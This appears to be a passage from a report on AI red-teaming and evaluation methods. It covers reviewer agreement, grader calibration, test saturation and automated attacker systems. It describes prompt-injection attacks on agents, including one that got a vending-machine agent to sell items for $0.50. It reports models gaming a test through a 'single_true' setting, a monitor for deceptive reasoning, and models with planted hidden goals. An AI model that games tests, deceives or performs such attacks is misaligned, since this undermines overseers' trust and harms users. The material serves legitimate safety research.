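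Reviewers can also be inconsistent with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested for this by giving reviewers five questions twice to see whether their scores matched. If a reviewer often contradicts her own earlier scores, comparing her scores with a colleague's won't reveal much until she has a clearer guide or more rest.

At 15 minutes an answer, one expert needs 250 hours to score 1,000 answers, and having a second expert score them all takes another 250. If the second expert scores only a random tenth, this adds 25 hours. That is usually enough to reveal a badly written scoring guide, but it leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected.

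### Measuring agreement

The share of answers on which reviewers agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers read 100 transcripts, each calls 10 of them harmful, and they agree on 90. Their verdicts must then look like this:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **First reviewer: harmless** | 5 | 85 |

The reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them called harmful. Their 90% agreement rate is high mainly because most of the transcripts were obviously harmless.

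Cohen's kappa, a two-reviewer relative of the Fleiss's kappa that Ganguli and colleagues used, corrects for the agreement that reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer had picked 10 transcripts at random, both would call a given transcript harmful with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would call it harmless with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and

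κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each reviewer had called 50 of the 100 transcripts harmful and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Because kappa depends on the share of answers judged harmful, it is risky to compare kappas from samples where that share differs.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows the same effect. It compares a language model's verdicts on mental health counselling with those of two experts. The model agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of answers and with the second on 80%, but kappa was lower for the first expert (0.33) than for the second (0.39). The model and the first expert both called the great majority of answers harmful, so they would often have agreed by chance.

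Kappa is also uncertain in small samples. With 100 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77, or from almost no agreement beyond chance to good agreement. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many transcripts.

Few published figures cover expert judgements of dangerous content. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three chemical and biological experts to score how well models resisted pressure to break their rules and how usable any resulting harmful content was. Their intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when experts give each answer nearly the same score, was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for usability.

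An intraclass correlation is a different measure from kappa, so these figures can't be compared directly with the kappas above. Three experts are also too few to show how much specialists in general would agree.

Experts can agree and still be wrong about which risks matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so it may be no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker slips hostile instructions into a model's input, first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incident data prompt injection came twelfth and misinformation second. The incident ranking isn't a reliable standard either, because people notice and report some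 failures more readily than others. But a developer that measures only agreement among its experts won't detect errors they all share.

### How instructions change what testers find

Calibration makes scores more consistent, but testers' instructions also affect which attacks they try. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others supplied a detailed list of harms with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

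To measure the effect of these differences, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for each of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at each of three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For example, the least detailed instructions on physical harm named only "physical harm", while the most detailed named a particular poison.

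Feffer and colleagues used the same model again to turn each set into 100 attacks, which it revised in response to the answers it got. They aimed these at five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained, and another language model judged which of those had succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high detail about the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
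| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with definitions of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |

More detailed instructions reduced the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, and only psychological harm had its highest rate at the highest level of detail. On the most heavily guarded of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to about 5% with more specific ones, probably because naming a poison triggered refusals. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and as target.

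The evidence on detail is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail. Examples were already present or absent in each of the five original sets of instructions, and with so few sets, some other difference between them could explain the gap. The four properties in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results. Feffer and colleagues say that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model, but they count the choice of harm as part of the instructions, and that choice had a larger effect than the remaining differences between the five originals.

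The main limitation is that all the attackers were language models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lowered the success rate because they triggered safety refusals, which wouldn't happen to a person who read the same definition. People may also get bored, misunderstand long instructions or ignore them. Removing definitions from human testers' instructions on this evidence would therefore be a mistake, especially since reviewers need definitions to score consistently. A developer could give testers a loose brief for finding failures and reviewers a precise guide for scoring the results.

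Including example attacks in the instructions may raise red-teamers' success rate by giving them something to copy, but a hundred copies of one attack add little coverage. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing their main features when the full text would be dangerous. Readers could then tell whether a campaign that reported no psychological harm had asked anyone to look for it.

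### Protecting testers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries its own risks because testers have to help create disturbing material, whereas content moderators read what other people have made. For instance, a tester may spend hours writing as a white supremacist would to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda. They cite interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and feeling worse about themselves as they got better at the work.

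People may feel guilty about deceiving a machine. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real still showed physical signs of stress, though the stress was weaker when the character communicated only by text.

Researchers do not yet know how common lasting harm is among red-teamers or how many hours of exposure are safe. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study generally felt positive about the task. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the work's psychological effects, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes such research as limited.

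Pendse and colleagues propose measures from other professions that involve similar strain:

- **Actors** step out of a role and talk about how it felt. Red-teamers could use a separate computer profile or chat application for attacks and then debrief with colleagues.
- **Therapists** benefit from a varied caseload, and managers could rotate testers between distressing topics and milder ones.
- **Conflict photographers** learn their own warning signs, such as heavier drinking, tearfulness or doubts about the purpose of their work, and cut back when these appear. Some also have a small ritual before and after they look at disturbing images.

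Pendse and colleagues also suggest that companies employ current or former red-teamers part-time to notice distress and direct people to help. An association across companies, like the actors' unions, could negotiate paid debriefing time and health insurance for contractors. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws that testers find, but may leave testers free to discuss how the work affected them. These ideas are plausible, but the researchers based them on other jobs and did not test any of them on red-teamers.

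People also need to know what a task involves before they accept it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports on design sessions with 15 task creators, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. The three groups had different expectations about how to warn workers of the risks, so a developer that hires through a platform can't assume that the platform will give an adequate warning. Volunteers at public events are even more exposed, because they get only the support the organisers choose to provide.

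Long exposure to harmful content may also affect reviewers' scores. Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators tend to become less sensitive to what they see. If the same happens to red-teamers, a reviewer might score an answer as less harmful in her third month than in her first, and a developer could mistake the change for an improvement in the model. Developers could detect this shift if they have reviewers rescore some old answers mixed in with the new ones. Rotating reviewers might help prevent it, although each newcomer would need calibration.

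### Keeping human expertise central

Automating the attacks would spare people from playing the attacker, but someone still has to check the output. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed their simulated attacks, they read model-generated accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that tools should make testers more skilled and leave them in control, because people who rely too heavily on automation may lose the freedom to use their own judgement.

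Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who came from universities, Google, Microsoft and Humane Intelligence, organised the HEARTS workshop at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in Barcelona in April 2026. Their paper, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), argues that companies have adopted generative AI faster than anyone has built the means to test it responsibly, and that testing has to grow without exhausting the people it depends on. It proposes shared libraries of test scenarios, prompts that help red-teamers take on a role, and ways to calibrate automated tests against expert judgement. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet show that any of these tools saves expert time or finds more failures.

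Few practitioners have the resources for much human evaluation. Most of the 22 interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trusted people more than automated judges, but only eight included any human evaluation in their work. Most had no stated criteria for choosing evaluators. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for anyone to read. A tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues thought experts in many fields should write the first examples and principles, which developers could then use to train automated tools. He said new fields have no earlier data for such tools to learn from.

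## Turning expert findings into reusable tests

When an expert tester reports a flaw, a developer can build a test from the report and run it on every later version of the model. Ahmad and colleagues consider this step critical because another campaign would cost far more. But in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) argue that red-teaming findings rarely reach a permanent test set. The five practitioners they interviewed, who built products such as banking chatbots, often kept their test cases in informal collections.

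### From a finding to a test

The conversion usually has six steps:

1. **Collect seeds.** Staff pick out the expert prompts that exposed a real problem.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model rewrites each seed many times, changing the wording, the topic or the supposed reason for asking.
3. **Write a scoring guide.** Experts define what counts as a failure.
4. **Build an automated grader.** This is usually another language model, which reads each answer alongside the guide and gives a verdict.
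5. **Check the grader.** Experts score a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.
6. **Rerun the test.** The developer repeats it on each new version and looks into any change in the results.

OpenAI turned some of the red-team findings on DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, into automated tests. A language model turned each user's request into a detailed prompt, which DALL-E 3 used to draw the picture. Red-teamers found that the system could produce misleading images, sexually explicit ones and images of self-harm. For some of these problems, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to comply with the rules.

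The test took little human effort, partly because nobody had to look at images. But a text check can miss an innocent-sounding prompt that still produces a forbidden image. Testers had got past an earlier filter this way, using "visual synonyms". GPT-4 also wrote the variants and judged the results, so any kind of harm it failed to recognise would probably be missing from the prompts and overlooked in the answers.

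Variants of the same prompt also add less information than an equal number of independent prompts. Kaur applied a survey formula to families of prompts. Under that formula, with a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts made from five seeds provide about as much information as 46 independent ones, while 500 made from 50 seeds provide about as much as 263. A developer with a small test set should therefore ask experts for more seeds before asking a model for more variants.

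Experts can also label some of the variants themselves. Lee and Kahng built a tool in which a user marks a bad answer and writes a short reason. The tool generates a few similar cases for the user to label, which shows whether the reason still holds when the details change. It adds the labeled cases to a test set and uses them to guide an automated grader. In a controlled study with 16 people, the tool helped participants build larger test sets and write more precise instructions for the model than a simpler tool did. The participants were adjusting a model's instructions for a single application, so the study is only indirect evidence about testing frontier models. Still, a virologist could use the same method to show where she draws the line between textbook biology and dangerous detail.

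Some findings lead to a new kind of test. GPT-4's red-teamers discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read. The testers' main contribution was recognizing that this ability needed measuring.

### Two tests built with biologists

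For dangerous capabilities, experts may have to write the whole test. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to measure whether a model can find laboratory mistakes that people usually learn to avoid through practice. The company asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write out procedures they had used, including the exact steps, equipment and reagents. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientists had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not simply recall the original.

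The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question introduced a realistic mistake, such as poor mixing of a sample, and described the failed result. The model had to explain what went wrong and how to fix it. After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test to provide a human baseline, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold for concern.

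That threshold is uncertain because only two or three of the 12 people scored at or above it. With 156 questions, a model's score also has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points, and probably more, because questions about the same procedure are related. GPT-5's reasoning model scored one point higher than o3, a difference far too small to show that it was better. A developer can use the test to judge roughly whether a model performs like a good specialist, but it is much less useful for comparing two similar models.

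OpenAI also used long-form questions about making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. It wrote the questions and detailed scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose staff had worked with dangerous pathogens in a national security setting. A version of o1-preview without safeguards automatically graded the answers. A biosecurity expert checked its scores, and OpenAI adjusted the guides and the grader in response.

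A grader with a detailed guide needs less expertise than the people who wrote the guide, because it mainly checks whether an answer contains the right points. This may be why OpenAI could use o1-preview, which was nearly a year old, to grade GPT-5. But a grader that relies heavily on a guide may reject a correct answer that the guide's writers hadn't thought of. OpenAI didn't report how often the grader and the expert agreed, and one expert's scores don't show where other specialists would have scored differently.

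### From nuclear expertise to a safeguard

Expert knowledge can also go into a filter that runs while people use a model. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

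Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. To test it, the company generated hundreds of prompts from examples supplied by the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 and that none came from real users' conversations, to protect users' privacy. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

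The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7% (95% confidence). The accuracy may also be too high if Anthropic measured it on prompts it had already used to improve the classifier.

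False alarms matter far more in real use, because so few conversations are dangerous. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is about building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten flags would be correct, even though the classifier labeled about 99% of the conversations correctly.

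When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but company testers may phrase their requests more plainly than someone trying to hide what they are doing. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, which could save them from repeating the year of expert testing.

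### Checking the grader

Developers check an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. OpenAI did this for a grader with web access that it used to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers. People independently checked claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it on about 75% of them. In the disagreements, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more genuine errors than the people did.

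This result shows why a low agreement rate doesn't always mean the grader is bad. But people who already trust a grader may favor it when they review a disagreement. In a fairer check, a third person would choose between the two verdicts without knowing which came from the grader.

Developers also need to know which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a monitor that looked for deception in models' written reasoning. On an internal test set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. On conversations representative of real use, it flagged 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. This suggests that GPT-5 was less deceptive, but the monitor would also have flagged it less often if its deception was harder to detect than o3's.

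Some grading errors favour a particular style of answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, gives points for meeting specific criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to score. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' use of AI, OpenAI now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that this deduction lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, because its answers averaged 3,185 characters.

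A poor grader can also limit how high any model can score. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found that the test's public grader couldn't always identify which part of the code had caused a problem, so it marked some correct answers as wrong. OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate the cause and reported the improvement to the test's maintainers.

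### Correcting a grader with a few expert labels

If a developer knows roughly how often a grader is wrong, it can correct the overall result without asking experts to read every answer. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the grader's verdicts on a large set of outputs with expert labels on a small random sample:

estimate = grader's mean on all outputs + mean of (expert − grader) on the labelled outputs

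A verdict counts as 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Suppose a grader flags 6% of 10,000 outputs, and experts label 400 of them with these results:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: harmful** | 17 | 9 |
| **Grader: harmless** | 3 | 371 |

The grader made nine false alarms and missed three harmful outputs, so it flagged six more outputs than the experts did. Six out of 400 is 1.5%, and subtracting this from 6% gives an estimate of 4.5%. The 95% margin of error is

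1.96 × √(V/n + v/N)

Here n is the number of labelled outputs (400) and N is the total (10,000). V is the variance of the differences between expert and grader, about 0.030, and v is the variance of the grader's verdicts, about 0.056. The margin comes to 1.8 percentage points.

If the developer used only the 400 expert labels, it would estimate a rate of 20/400, or 5%, with a margin of 2.1 points. It would need about 590 labels to get the smaller margin without the grader. The grader therefore saves about 190 expert labels, or nearly 48 hours of work at 15 minutes per label.

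This gain depends on how often the grader agrees with the experts. The next table repeats the example, changing only the grader's mistakes on the 400 labelled outputs.

| False alarms and misses | Agreement with experts | Margin of error | Labels alone needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 99% | 1.1 points | About 1,550 |
| 9 and 3 | 97% | 1.8 points | About 590 |
| 14 and 6 | 95% | 2.2 points | About 370 |

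The grader in the last row agrees with experts 95% of the time, yet using it makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the labels alone. As with human reviewers, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a grader is useful when so few outputs are harmful. A later version of the method limits the loss of precision by giving the grader's verdicts less weight. If each verdict counted for half as much, the estimate from the 400 labels would be as precise as one from about 580 labels alone, even with the worst grader in the table.

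The method assumes the experts are right. If the grader is better than the people checking it, as OpenAI concluded about its factual-error grader, the correction can make the result worse. The labelled outputs must also be a random sample of the full set. Staff who send experts only the most alarming answers will learn about false alarms but not about harmful outputs that the grader missed.

Very rare failures are also hard to rule out. If the experts find no missed harmful outputs among the 400, the grader could still have missed up to about 75 in the full 10,000, by the rule of three. More labels would help, but their cost rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. For the most serious risks, experts may need to read every flagged answer as well as a random sample of the others.

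Each new model also needs some new labels, because the grader may make different errors on its answers. If the model writes longer answers, hedges more or makes subtler mistakes, the old correction would be wrong. A developer can still reuse the prompts and the scoring guide on every version.

### How tests wear out

Even a well-made test gradually becomes less useful. One reason is saturation, when the best models do so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. For example, OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that its recent models handled its standard set of requests for forbidden content almost perfectly, and that it would soon stop publishing the results.

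Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble real use, in several languages and with many messages. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. On this harder test, GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in handling threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers then read the answers about sexual exploitation and found that they broke the rules but not severely, which the grader's pass-or-fail verdict had not shown.

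Building a test from cases that older models fail also gives a new model an advantage. A new model with as many weaknesses as its predecessor, but different ones, would still score better. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a fixed set of jailbreak prompts it used to test Astra. It had designed the prompts to break earlier models, so it expected those models to score lower. A fairer comparison would also include failures that testers found in the new model.

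A model can score close to 100% on a safety test and still be vulnerable. On OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection hidden in outside content such as web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts explain some of the gap between the two tests, but the competition attacks still showed room for improvement that was barely visible in OpenAI's test. Old tests remain useful for checking that fixed flaws haven't returned, which is why OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra.

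Refusals can also make a capability test harder to interpret. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, but would have scored 90% if every refusal had counted as correct. The higher score is a cautious upper limit, and Astra's true ability could be anywhere between the two. Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse would narrow the range.

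### Leaked answers and wrong settings

A model may also do well because the answers were in its training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and completed the attack with a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI said the score might be artificially high for this reason.

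OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data cutoff. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the original. The new flaws may be harder and OpenAI may have scored them differently, so leakage may not explain Sol's whole drop. The new version will also be useful only briefly, since a later model's training data may include descriptions of the same flaws.

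The answer can also leak from the test itself. In one biology test, a model had to choose from five proteins designed to attach to a target, without being told how many would work. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one would, from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI's staff discovered this by reading records of the models' work, and it was one reason they retired the test.

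In another retired biology test, models designed DNA sequences, and a prediction program called BPNet scored them in place of a laboratory experiment. OpenAI worried that a better model might learn to imitate BPNet's mistakes and score higher without getting any better at biology. The same could happen with any automated grader if developers train models against it or use its scores to choose between versions.

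Ordinary mistakes in running a test can be just as hard to notice. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores because the original runs had used the wrong configuration. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 63.4 in the launch announcement to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's score stayed at 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. Other differences in how OpenAI ran the two tests may explain some of the change.

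Both scores look plausible, so a reader could not have spotted the mistake from the number alone. A similar error in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is. Developers can reduce this risk by first running each test on an older model with a known score, and by having someone read a few complete transcripts before the results are published.

### The cost of renewal

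Building a replacement test mostly takes expert time. OpenAI hasn't said how many hours TroubleshootingBench took, so the times in this example are rough assumptions. If a scientist spent eight hours writing each procedure and its questions, and a reviewer spent another two, the 52 procedures would take 520 hours. If the 12 baseliners each spent ten minutes on each of the 156 questions, they would add 312 hours, for a total of 832.

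Spread over ten models, that would be only 83 hours each, but tests don't always stay useful for that many models. OpenAI described TroubleshootingBench in August 2025, and by September 2026 it was considering retiring the test as nearly saturated. Astra scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct, so it still missed many questions. But both scores are well above the expert threshold of 36.4%, so the test can provide little more evidence about whether a model can match a good specialist.

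Replacing tests often also makes it harder to track progress over several years. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its rules, graders and test questions. A developer can partly solve this by running both the old and new test on the same few models before retiring the old one. This takes computing time but few expert hours, unless the old grader also needs rechecking.

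OpenAI's newest biology tests use unpublished laboratory results, so experts don't have to write an answer for every question. One test uses measurements of 411 small changes to a human protein called SHP2. The model receives about half of the results and predicts the rest, and OpenAI compares its predictions with the measurements. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, and the score doesn't depend on an automated grader's judgement.

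Experts still have to decide what score would be worrying. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside specialists about its three new tests and set provisional thresholds, but said setting them was difficult. For SHP2, the threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. SHP2 isn't dangerous in itself, so specialists also have to judge how relevant the result is to designing a pathogen. OpenAI is still working with them on this and expects to update the data.

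## Using AI systems as testers

In automated red-teaming, one AI system writes probes for another and adapts them to its answers, so it can also look for failures that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. It can make thousands of attempts in a few hours, and some companies say it cuts weeks of testing to hours. People still have to choose what it looks for and decide which of its findings are real.

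### How the loop works

Most systems repeat the same cycle:

1. **Goal.** A person describes a failure in words, such as "get the shopping assistant to buy something its user did not ask for".
2. **Probe.** An attacker model writes a message or document meant to cause that failure.
3. **Answer.** The target model replies, or acts if it has tools.
4. **Grade.** A program or another model judges whether the attacker reached the goal.
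5. **Revision.** The attacker reads the answer and the grade, then tries something different until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
6. **Report.** The system ranks the results, and a person reads those that look most serious.

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the middle of this cycle in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which produced the 500,000 questions for Gopher. People supplied a classifier that recognised offensive replies and a short instruction telling a language model to write questions. More than 18,000 of the questions, less than 4%, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it when a question drew an offensive reply. Its success rate rose above 40%, but most of its questions became versions of the same one, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

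Attacker models learn to produce whatever their grader rewards. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker trained against a typical content filter may learn to draw out only profanity, even if the filter can recognise other harms. One remedy is to give the attacker more specific goals. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 suggest examples of illicit advice, such as how to steal a car, and trained a separate attacker to pursue each one.

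Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue goals that were not in its training data. A person describes a goal in words, and a large model then writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request and a marking guide. The researchers used this material to train a small attacker with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on new goals with detectors that had not been used in training. It succeeded more often than the same model had before training.

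### OpenAI's GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) say training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They believe it is the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red receives a goal, the user's latest message and one item it may alter, such as an email or part of a web page. It can usually test drafts on the target a limited number of times before submitting a final attack. The researchers decide what a realistic attacker could control, and programs and language models reject attacks that exceed those limits.

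During training, GPT-Red played against several defender models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for a valid attack that worked, while a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If defenders hadn't been required to finish the task, they could have earned the reward by doing nothing. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With several defenders, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. Many attacks designed for one of nine models failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight.

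Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red outside its training tasks. In one trial, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In another trial, it tried to extract private data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model made similar progress on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

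OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted nearly all of them. On one set of prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate fell below 4%. The training worked against GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 may have learned only to recognise GPT-Red's style. Attacks written by people are a better check. OpenAI reran a set of human attacks from a 2025 competition, and every one was judged to have failed after a person corrected one wrong verdict. But the attackers had targeted older models and had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

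Gray Swan estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time, which is consistent with the low rate for GPT-Red. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 26% of the time. A success rate per attempt can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

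### Petri and Anthropic's auditing agents

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, tests models for worrying behaviour rather than weak safeguards. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as one to test whether a model would deceive its employer. An auditor model then plays the user, steers the conversation over many turns, and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most alarming transcripts first.

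Anthropic's first large run used 111 instructions on 14 models and measured how strongly each model showed these behaviours. The transcripts showed that some models tried to report wrongdoing at a fictional company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A researcher who saw only the number of reports might have concluded that the models had strong ethical principles, but the models may have been following a familiar story pattern.

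Anthropic tested a related set of agents on models with flaws it had planted, to find out how much such tools miss. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that had to work out a model's hidden goal and could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigators. A simpler agent, which held hundreds of short conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

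Anthropic had earlier set the same kind of puzzle for four human teams, and three of them solved it. The teams had days, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The comparison is too small and uneven to show how far the agents lag behind people. But because Anthropic knew the right answers, it could measure what the agents missed, which a developer can't do on an ordinary model.

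### ARES and the biology experts

Faculty, a British AI company, built the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES) with the biosecurity group SecureBio to help biology experts rather than replace them. Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, writes that experts sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore a whole area of misuse. In that time they can follow only a few lines of questioning, some of which lead nowhere.

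An expert gives ARES a topic. One component writes opening questions, and another holds a multi-turn conversation with the target. A rater scores each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, detail and the target's compliance, and cites passages to support its scores. The system uses high-scoring conversations to choose its next questions. The expert can sort the results by score, open any conversation and take over from the automated attacker at any point.

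Seven SecureBio experts tried ARES on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert worked with ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and Faculty varied the order in case practice or tiredness affected the results. The experts generated hundreds of conversations across their ARES sessions, while in the chat window they held a median of five per session, although some ran to 50 messages.

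The experts generally gave the models higher risk scores after using ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in willingness to help, which rose for both models. Scores probably rose in part because the experts saw more conversations, and the most alarming of 200 will usually look worse than the most alarming of five. Seeing more conversations is useful if the experts would otherwise have missed a dangerous answer. But a higher risk score from an ARES session than from an earlier manual session doesn't by itself show that the model has become more dangerous.

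Several experts said ARES found more detailed and usable answers. They preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine judgement, and had mixed trust in the automated scores. Faculty hasn't yet shown that ARES works on models with strong safeguards, or that learning from high-scoring conversations improves its later questions.

### What the throughput figures measure

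The most striking claim about speed comes from Dreadnode, a security company that offers automated red-teaming software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports a test of Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in 2025. An operator described the aims in ordinary language, and an AI agent chose the attacks, wrote the code and ran it. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks aimed at 68 harmful goals, with 7,727 trials in total, or about 43 a minute.

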